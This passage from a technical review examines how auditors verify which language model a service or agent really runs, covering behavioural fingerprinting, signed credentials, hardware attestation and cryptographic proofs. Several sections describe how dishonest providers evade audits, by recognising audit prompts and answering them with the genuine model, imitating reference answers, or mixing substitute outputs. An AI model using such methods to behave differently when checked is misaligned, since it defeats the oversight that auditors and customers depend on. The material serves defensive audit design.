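|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 95.5% | 97.9% | 98.8% |
| 10 | 15 | 91.0% | 95.3% | 97.4% |
| 15 | 10 | 83.3% | 92.5% | 96.0% |
| 20 | 5 | 79.7% | 89.9% | 94.5% |

Rejecting unenrolled models gets harder as the verifier enrols more models, because an unenrolled model has more references it could resemble. With 20 enrolled models and a 5% target, CAPTA accepted 10.1% of unenrolled probes and correctly named 94.7% of enrolled ones. Both figures are better than LIDAR's, but they are based on answers taken directly from the models. Inside an agent, warnings and other context could change a genuine model's answers enough to raise the false reject rate.

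### Recognising an agent from conversation

Some agents, such as customer-service assistants, can be reached only through conversation. In *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) used a second language model to hold ordinary conversations with such agents. A classifier trained on the agents' word choice and style identified the base model, out of six, 98% of the time. The test was closed-set, and adding a model would require retraining the classifier.

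White and colleagues' other method is closer to few-shot verification of the whole agent, meaning the model together with its system prompt. It uses a cross-encoder, a network that reads two conversations together and estimates whether they came from the same agent. They trained it on agents with 15 system prompts and tested it on agents with five others. To enrol a new agent, the verifier only has to store conversations with it.

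The test was hard because the two agents in each impostor pair used the same model and differed only in their system prompts. The AUC was 0.77 with one conversation from each agent and 0.94 with 50. Error rates were substantial even with 50 conversations, where a false accept rate of 7.3% came with a false reject rate of 23.9%. With one conversation, a false accept rate of 9.5% came with a false reject rate of 63.3%.

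The method also worked on five airlines' public chat assistants. After White and colleagues removed the airlines' names, randomised the flight details and dropped the first turn, the AUC was 0.87 with one comparison and 0.93 with 50. For conversations with suspected scammers, the AUC was 0.81 after the researchers removed messages that the same account had repeated. In both cases, "same agent" meant the same airline or account, so the results don't show whether the method would detect a new model behind an unchanged service.

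### Browsing agents

When an agent operates a web browser, the site can also record how it types, scrolls and clicks. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) recorded seven browsing agents and 56 students as they booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum on a test website. A classifier that used only these behaviours told the agents and humans apart almost perfectly, with an F1 score above 0.999 out of 1. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases found.

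But FP-Agent identifies the product, and many of its clues come from the harness. Skyvern's code, for example, inserts most of a long text at once and types only the last 20 characters as separate keystrokes. Browser Use clears each text field before filling it, which produces an extra event that the site can record. These behaviors would remain if the operator of either agent replaced the underlying model, so FP-Agent could confirm the product and miss the substitution.

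Behaviour also depends on the task. When the classifier had trained on shopping and forum posts but not on booking flights, its F1 score on flight booking fell to 0.63. Adding browser details, such as screen size and fonts, raised it to 0.97, but those details mostly reflect the computer the agent runs on. The classifier was not designed to recognise unenrolled agents, and it must be retrained to add a new agent.

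### Is an agent's behaviour stable enough?

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) argues that agents have "no stable behavioral anchor" comparable to a fingerprint or a face, because sampling can produce different outputs from the same input and a configuration change can alter an agent's behaviour between enrolment and a later action.

Verifiers compare distributions of outputs instead of single outputs, so random variation is not a serious obstacle to identifying the model. CAPTA and LIDAR both found consistent differences between current models, although LIDAR's open-set errors show that closely related models can still be hard to separate.

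The results more strongly support the concern about configuration. OpenClaw's warning caused a ten-question check to miss Claude Sonnet 5 about a third of the time. LIDAR uses separate references for each harness, and Wang and colleagues have not tested it with an unknown harness. CAPTA could reuse its references across four agents but needed more answers to do so reliably.

Otsuka and colleagues also call verification at one point in time "inherently incomplete", which is true however accurate the check is. A service can pass LIDAR's six tasks in the morning and switch models in the afternoon. Regular checks shorten the time a substitution can go unnoticed, but they cannot show which model the service used between checks.

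### What a signed credential proves

An agent can also identify itself with a digital signature. Its operator creates two linked keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. The agent signs a request with the private key, and the recipient checks the signature with the public key. A valid signature shows that the sender had access to the private key, but not which model wrote the request.

Several kinds of credential build on signatures like these:

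| Credential | What a valid one shows |
|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | The holder of a particular key signed the web request |
| Decentralised identifier | The agent, or whoever runs it, controls the matching private key |
| SPIFFE certificate | A recognised process or container is running |
| Verifiable credential | A named issuer signed a claim about the agent |
| Delegation token | A person or organisation authorised certain actions |

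Otsuka and colleagues write that a SPIFFE certificate "authenticates the container and not the content". An operator can load a different model into the same system, keep the key and still produce valid signatures. A thief who copies the key can also produce valid signatures from another system.

Putting the model's name in the credential does not solve this problem. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier identity scheme that lists a hash of the model, a short code calculated from its files. An issuer vouches for the hash, but nothing compares it with the running model. Ramil and colleagues propose adding a behavioural check that would detect a swap. Their formal proofs for the design depend on assumptions about the system and do not provide measured error rates. Proving directly which weights are running requires attestation of the model itself.

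Credentials are also voluntary. Wang and colleagues studied seven browsing agents and list four as not using Web Bot Auth. They note that agents that use it can choose when to sign. When they turned on Cloudflare's free controls against AI bots, only Manus was fully blocked. Manus appears in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, so it was probably blocked because it had identified itself.

A credential is still useful alongside a behavioural check. At enrolment, a signature can confirm that the references came from the developer's own service. During an audit, it can link a probe to a particular operator, so the verifier knows whom to ask for an explanation if the behaviour doesn't match the claimed model.

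## Impostors that imitate the references

A provider that expects an audit can alter its substitute model to give answers that resemble the enrolled references. It can also use the genuine model for the audit and the substitute for everyone else. Researchers have measured most error rates for few-shot verifiers on impostors that used neither method.

### The limit on any test of outputs

If an impostor's answers to the verifier's prompts have exactly the same distribution as the authorised model's, no test of those answers can tell the two systems apart, however many the verifier collects. *Post-Audit Mirage* (2026) proves this for audits of AI agents, using a standard statistical argument.

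A verifier bases its decision on the answers and sometimes on random numbers of its own, such as the shuffles in a permutation test. If the answers have the same distribution for both systems, so does the decision. Let $p$ be the probability that the verifier accepts, $q$ the probability that it rejects and $r$ the probability that it declines to decide. All three are the same for both systems, so $p$ is the false accept rate, $q$ is the false reject rate, and $p+q=1-r$. The larger error rate is therefore at least half of $1-r$:

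$$\max(p,q)\ \ge\ \frac{1-r}{2}$$

If the verifier always gives a verdict, its two error rates add up to 100%, so one that rejects 5% of genuine probes will accept 95% of the imitator's. Abstaining helps only a little. A verifier that abstains 20% of the time still has at least one error rate of 40% or more.

An impostor becomes hard to detect well before it matches the authorised model perfectly. In the colour example, the authorised model answered "red" 70% of the time and the impostor 40%, and 50 answers were enough to keep the sum of the best test's error rates to at most about 0.092. If the provider alters the impostor to answer "red" 65% of the time, guaranteeing the same bound takes about 1,670 answers.

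That figure assumes that the verifier knows both distributions exactly. A reference built from 20 stored answers has a standard error of about 0.10, about twice the 0.05 gap between the imitator and the authorised model. About 39% of such references will contain 13 reds or fewer, which puts them closer to the imitator than to the model that produced them. Because the gap is now a sixth of its original size, the verifier would need 36 times as many stored answers, or 720, to measure it with the same relative precision.

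An imitator only has to match what the verifier measures. Gao and colleagues' position-counting kernel ignores which words occur together, so an imitator can pass by using each word at each position as often as the authorised model does, even if it combines the words differently.

### Known prompts and all the others

Matching the authorised model on a few known prompts is much easier than matching it on every prompt. For ten fixed one-word requests, the provider needs to reproduce only ten sets of answer frequencies, which it can learn from the official service. To pass on prompts that nobody has written yet, the substitute would have to behave like the authorised model in general, which a cheaper model usually can't do.

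*AgentProv* includes a small test of this difference. Its audit offers a model several equivalent tools, such as three calendars, and records which one the model picks. The researchers altered a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to copy the tool choices of a seven-billion-parameter model from the same family on 48 requests. The audit found no significant difference between the two models on those requests (p = 1.00), but it rejected the imitator on 12 other requests (p = 0.013). The test covered only one pair of models, but it shows that an imitator can learn the answers to an audit without learning the behaviour the audit is meant to sample.

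In a larger test, *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) found that weak models altered to imitate stronger ones passed as the stronger model in 76 to 95% of LLMmap checks and 23 to 60% of Model Equality tests. The unaltered weak models passed 7 to 43% of the Model Equality tests. All the models were old and small, with at most 14 billion parameters.

A provider can also treat different prompts differently. Zhu and colleagues describe this with a routing function. Let $w(x)$ be the probability that the provider sends prompt $x$ to the substitute. The endpoint's answers $y$ then have the distribution

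$$P(y\mid x)=\big(1-w(x)\big)\,P_{\text{claimed}}(y\mid x)+w(x)\,P_{\text{substitute}}(y\mid x)$$

An audit provides evidence about $w(x)$ only for the kinds of prompt it contains, so a provider can evade it by setting $w(x)$ to 0 for those prompts and 1 for all others. Zhu and colleagues also allow $w$ to depend on earlier requests, so a provider could start with the genuine model and switch once a customer's traffic looked ordinary.

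### Four ways to evade an audit

Cai and colleagues examined how well common auditing methods work when a provider serves a quantised copy of the model, randomly substitutes another model, recognises the audit, or restricts what its endpoint reveals. They ran experiments on quantisation and random substitution, and relied mainly on argument for the other two.

| Method | Result with quantised copies | Other ways to defeat it |
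|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 48.7–51.7% correct, where guessing gives 50% | Not tested |
| Asking the model what it is | Original and copy name the same family; questions about size or precision succeed less than 5% of the time | A system prompt that names another model |
| MMD test | Rejects fewer than 20% of copies of smaller models | Substituting at random |
| Benchmark scores | Within half a percentage point on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam | Recognising the questions; hiding the temperature |
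| Token probabilities | Strongest signal, but no detection rate given | Withholding the probabilities |

Cai and colleagues trained classifiers on 10,000 answers from each version of four models, using four text encoders. Even with this much data, the classifiers could not usefully distinguish an original from its 8-bit copy in any of the 32 comparisons. Benchmarks were little better at telling them apart. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the 8-bit copy of Llama-3 70B scored higher than the original, at 33.2% against 29.6%.

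One experiment on random substitution mixed answers from two 70-billion-parameter Llama models with answers from their 8-bit copies. The MMD test can detect these copies when they write all the answers. When the copies wrote only 20% of the answers, the test rejected the mixture about 5% of the time, which is how often it rejects an honest endpoint. This fits the arithmetic, since replacing a fifth of the answers leaves a fifth of the signal, which takes 25 times as many answers to detect.

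An 8-bit copy resembles the original very closely, so a different substitute might have been easier to catch. API-TAIL usually detected other models even when they wrote only 10% of the answers. Cai and colleagues' result is therefore strong evidence that a provider can hide a quantised copy by mixing its answers with the original's, but weaker evidence that mixing would hide a different model.

In audit-aware serving, the provider looks for prompts that match a published test set and answers them with the genuine model or with stored answers from it. All other prompts go to the substitute, which therefore doesn't need to imitate the genuine model. Cai and colleagues point out that the provider can also return the genuine token probabilities for the test prompts. They did not build such a system to measure how reliably it recognises audits, but recognising them is easy when the prompts are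 fixed and public.

Restricting the endpoint's output mainly affects methods that use token probabilities. Cai and colleagues consider these probabilities the strongest evidence that software alone can provide, because even a small change to the weights alters them. But their experiment measured how stable the probabilities are, not how often comparing them catches a substitute. The same model gave slightly different values on different graphics processors and with different inference software. A stricter check, comparing answers word for word with sampling turned off, failed because legitimate deployments of the same model can give different answers. Across 100 prompts, the answers from various services never exactly matched those of a local copy.

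In March 2025, four of 11 surveyed services returned no token probabilities. Two returned only the probability of the chosen token, three returned the top five and two the top 20. With probabilities for the whole vocabulary, a verifier could recover the width of the model's internal representation and recognise a substitute, because the probabilities lie in a space whose dimension equals that width. But no well-known service provided them, and several large providers had restricted a feature after researchers used it to reconstruct these probabilities.

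### Fresh and secret prompts

If a provider has learned the prompts, the verifier can switch to new ones. SPRINT protects image checks with a secret key that determines which pixels it measures. A prompt is harder to protect because the verifier has to reveal it to the provider it is checking. The verifier therefore needs a supply of new prompts that are easy to produce.

*KBF* creates its test questions by asking the official service for obscure facts, such as the boiling points of unusual chemicals, and repeating each question under different settings. It keeps the questions that the model answers consistently, even if the answer is wrong. A repeated mistake can be especially useful, because another model is unlikely to make the same one. In tests with four models, each model repeated its recorded answer on 84–93% of these questions, while the other three gave that answer 44–79% of the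 time.

The verifier checks an endpoint by counting the answers that differ from the recorded ones. It rejects the claim if there are more differences than the genuine model's inconsistency could plausibly explain. Among 16 commercial models, KBF detected all 155 substitutions that could have saved a provider money or trouble. It also accepted all 16 genuine endpoints, but that is too few to rule out a false reject rate of several per cent.

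Producing 3,696 questions for six flagship models cost $7.07, or about $1.20 per model. Each audit then cost at most 67 cents, with GPT-6 Astra the most expensive. A verifier can therefore afford a new set of questions for every audit.

A provider could recognise even new questions by their kind. Several hundred questions about boiling points and chromosome counts are easy to notice, and the provider could send them all to the genuine model. Rewording the questions helps to some extent. In each of four other formats, including ordinary questions sent one at a time, KBF detected all ten substitutions tested and rejected none of five genuine endpoints. The researchers did not test whether a provider could still recognise the reworded questions, and they state that KBF offers no security against a provider that recognises them perfectly.

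*AgentProv* similarly concedes that no test of tool choices will detect a provider that recognises a request, knows how often the authorised model picks each tool, and reproduces those frequencies. The paper recommends keeping some requests private, replacing them regularly and scoring them separately. If all requests were scored together, correct answers to the public ones could hide a failure on the private ones. An endpoint that passes on public requests and fails on private ones may be treating the two differently.

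### Audits drawn from ordinary traffic

A provider cannot single out audit queries that look like its other traffic. Zhu and colleagues designed their rank test with this in mind and took its prompts from real chatbot conversations. Sampling from real use also makes the verdict apply to more of the uses the customer cares about. If the verifier picks prompts at random from a customer's own requests, its results describe that customer's traffic, apart from sampling error.

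*KBF* notes that a provider could route requests by account, time or requested settings as well as by prompt. A new account that sends 200 unrelated prompts in ten minutes and then stops will stand out even if each prompt looks natural. An auditor therefore needs an account with an ordinary history, or the cooperation of a real customer.

A verifier with a local copy could apply the rank test to answers the customer has already received, without sending any audit prompts. Because the verifier would choose the answers afterwards, the provider could not know in advance which ones would be checked. With a closed model, the verifier would have to send the prompts for those answers to the official service, which costs money and may expose private data.

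Checking a random sample of the traffic makes partial substitution no easier to detect, because the sample contains the substitute's answers in the same small proportion as the rest of the traffic.

### More references and richer comparisons

Storing more reference answers helps detect an imperfect imitator, such as the one that says "red" 65% of the time, but it doesn't help detect an imitator that matches the answers exactly or a provider that uses the genuine model to answer the audit.

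Spreading the same number of answers over more prompts is often better. If an imitator is slightly wrong on each of 40 independent prompts, and every prompt is as informative as the colour question, the verifier can detect it with about 42 answers per prompt. The total is still about 1,670 answers, but the verifier no longer depends on one prompt that the provider may have learned to match more closely.

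The more features a test compares, the more an imitator has to match. An exact-match kernel can detect wrong combinations of words that the position-counting kernel misses. LIDAR was unaffected when researchers edited an agent's final message, because it also used the agent's commands and file changes. Zhang, Li and Wang similarly found that imitators passed LLMmap, which relies on a few recognisable queries, much more often than Gao and colleagues' test, which compares responses to general prompts.

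But a verifier that tightens its comparison to catch imitators may also reject honest endpoints for having a different system prompt. In the AgentProv study, the researchers ran five small models with and without system prompts, so every rejection was false. Gao and colleagues' test rejected 10 of 15 genuine cases and the rank test rejected 8, while the test of tool choices rejected one. In the KBF study, the researchers varied system prompts, temperatures and added reference material, and Gao and colleagues' test rejected 29 of 30 genuine cases, while KBF rejected none. Both papers were comparing their own method with its rivals, however, and a rival would do better with references collected under matching conditions.

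Comparisons of tool choices and obscure facts still work after such changes because they don't use most of the text. This makes them good evidence about the model, but it also means that an imitator that knows the requests has fewer things to match.

### What imitation costs the provider

A provider substitutes a cheaper model to save money, so imitating the original model helps only if it costs less than serving the original. The simplest imitations are cheap but do not work well. AgentProv told GPT-4o-mini that it was GPT-4o, then added a description of GPT-4o's overall preferences among tools, and finally added examples of its choices on other requests. The audit rejected GPT-4o-mini every time. Adding the examples made the match worse than giving no instructions at all, increasing the distance by 28%. For GPT-5.4-mini imitating GPT-5.4, the distance grew by 81%.

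An impostor does better by mixing in genuine answers from the claimed model. AgentProv accepted the mixture once GPT-4o answered half of the requests, or once GPT-5.4 answered 40% of them. The paper concludes that needing this many genuine answers limits the benefit of substitution, but the remaining benefit can be large. If the substitute costs a fifth as much to run as the claimed model, using it for half of the requests cuts running costs by 40%.

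KBF allows less. In simulations with two rounds of questions, it detected 95% of dishonest endpoints once they substituted on 15–55% of requests, depending on the pair of models. At 15%, the same provider would save only 12%. The simulations assumed the provider chose at random which requests to substitute.

A provider that can recognise audit requests can send only those to the genuine model. If auditors make a thousand of its million monthly requests, this adds only 0.1% of the cost of serving everyone honestly. The cost of imitation is therefore a real deterrent only when the provider cannot tell audits from other traffic.

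### Hardware attestation

The alternative to judging a system by its answers is to obtain evidence of what ran on the provider's machines. Attestation does this with a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a computer whose memory the machine's owner cannot read or change. Cai and colleagues describe how a provider could serve a language model this way:

1. The processor starts an isolated virtual machine and connects it securely to a graphics processor that supports the same protection.
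2. The processor calculates a hash of the operating system as it starts. This hash is called a measurement. A program covered by the measurement then checks the rest of the disk, including the software that runs the model.
3. That software checks the hash of the model's weights when it loads them.
4. The software also creates a key for its encrypted connections with customers, and the hardware issues a signed report containing the measurement.
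5. The customer checks the signature, compares the measurement with the one expected from the published software, and confirms that the connection uses the right key.

If these checks succeed, the customer knows which software is answering and that it will load only weights with a particular hash. The evidence covers every request sent over the connection, including those no auditor looks at, so the provider would gain nothing by recognising an audit. The weights can stay private, but the software that runs them must be open to inspection, since otherwise nobody could tell what the measured program does.

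The customer no longer has to trust the provider's honesty, but does have to trust the companies that make the processors, because a flaw in their hardware could undermine every report that depends on it. The customer also needs to know the right hash. Anyone can calculate it for an open model. For a closed model, the customer can confirm only that the weights behind a name haven't changed, so a provider that loaded a cheap model under an expensive name on the first day would pass every later check. The model's developer can prevent this by publishing the hash.

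If a reseller decrypts requests and forwards them, the customer's secure connection ends at the reseller. A genuine report from a machine further along then does not show that the customer's requests reached that machine.

The protection now slows models fairly little. Cai and colleagues ran Llama-3 8B on Nvidia's H100 and found that the protection reduced throughput by 15.4% with one request at a time but only 2.9% with 64 at once, which is closer to commercial use. The wait for the first word grew by 9–16%. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek and Copik (2025) measured a loss of 4–8% on the H100, which shrank as batches and inputs grew.

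*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports a performance loss on Nvidia's newer B200 of 1–3% with a well-configured system and 30–40% with standard settings. Asad and Grunseid work for a vendor, Confidential.ai. The low figure describes what a careful operator can achieve, and many providers may not match it.

Availability is a bigger obstacle than speed. Customers can already rent suitable machines, and *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) lists Google Cloud among the companies that support them. But many models run on other hardware. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) note in *IMMACULATE* that only certain Nvidia processors offer this protection, so providers using Google's, Amazon's or Huawei's own AI chips would need a costly redesign. Providers must also choose to offer attestation,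 and those substituting models have a strong incentive not to.

### Cryptographic records of inference

Cryptography can provide similar evidence without special hardware. The provider first publishes a commitment to its model, a short code that fixes the weights without revealing them. With each answer, it could then supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the committed model produced the answer but keeps the weights secret. Checking the proof is quick, but producing one for a large model takes a great deal of computation. Guo and colleagues add that earlier systems required models to use only whole-number arithmetic, which is inefficient on current graphics processors.

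The IMMACULATE system reduces the work of proving by requiring proof for only a few answers. While answering, the provider records the raw scores the model gives to possible next tokens and commits to them, so that it cannot change them later. An auditor sends requests that look like any customer's and asks for proof only after receiving the answers.

The provider must then prove how far its recorded scores are from those that the committed model would give at full precision. The calculation follows the same tokens as the original answer so that the scores can be compared. Ordinary rounding produces small differences with a predictable distribution. Using fewer bits than promised widens that distribution, and using another model shifts it towards larger differences. The auditor can therefore tolerate harmless variation between machines, which had caused the word-for-word comparison of answers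 to fail.

Guo and colleagues show that even a weak check is enough if the auditor repeats it. Suppose the provider cheats on 10% of requests, and the check exposes only 1% of the dishonest answers but never accuses an honest one. Each audited answer then has a 0.1% chance of exposing the provider. For a 95% chance of detection, the number of audited answers is

$$N=\frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1-0.1\times0.01)}\approx 3{,}000$$

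This number does not depend on how many requests the provider serves, so the overhead per request is tiny for a large service. The prototype reduced throughput by about 1%.

For their guarantee, Guo and colleagues assume that the auditor is honest, that the provider cheats on at least 10% of requests, and that the provider cannot tell audit requests from ordinary ones. If the provider can recognise audit requests, it can run the committed model for the auditor and the substitute for everyone else, just as it could with a behavioural test. Choosing the answers to prove from real customers' traffic would remove this weakness, because the provider would have to commit to its scores before knowing which answers would be chosen.

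As with attestation, someone must also confirm that the commitment belongs to the advertised model. For an open model, an auditor can calculate the commitment from the public weights if the provider discloses any random value used to create it. For a closed model, the customer must rely on the developer for this confirmation.

Attestation and cryptographic proofs could also improve few-shot verification. A verifier that enrols its references from a service that provides either can be much surer that the references are labelled correctly, and can then use them to check endpoints that provide only their answers as evidence.
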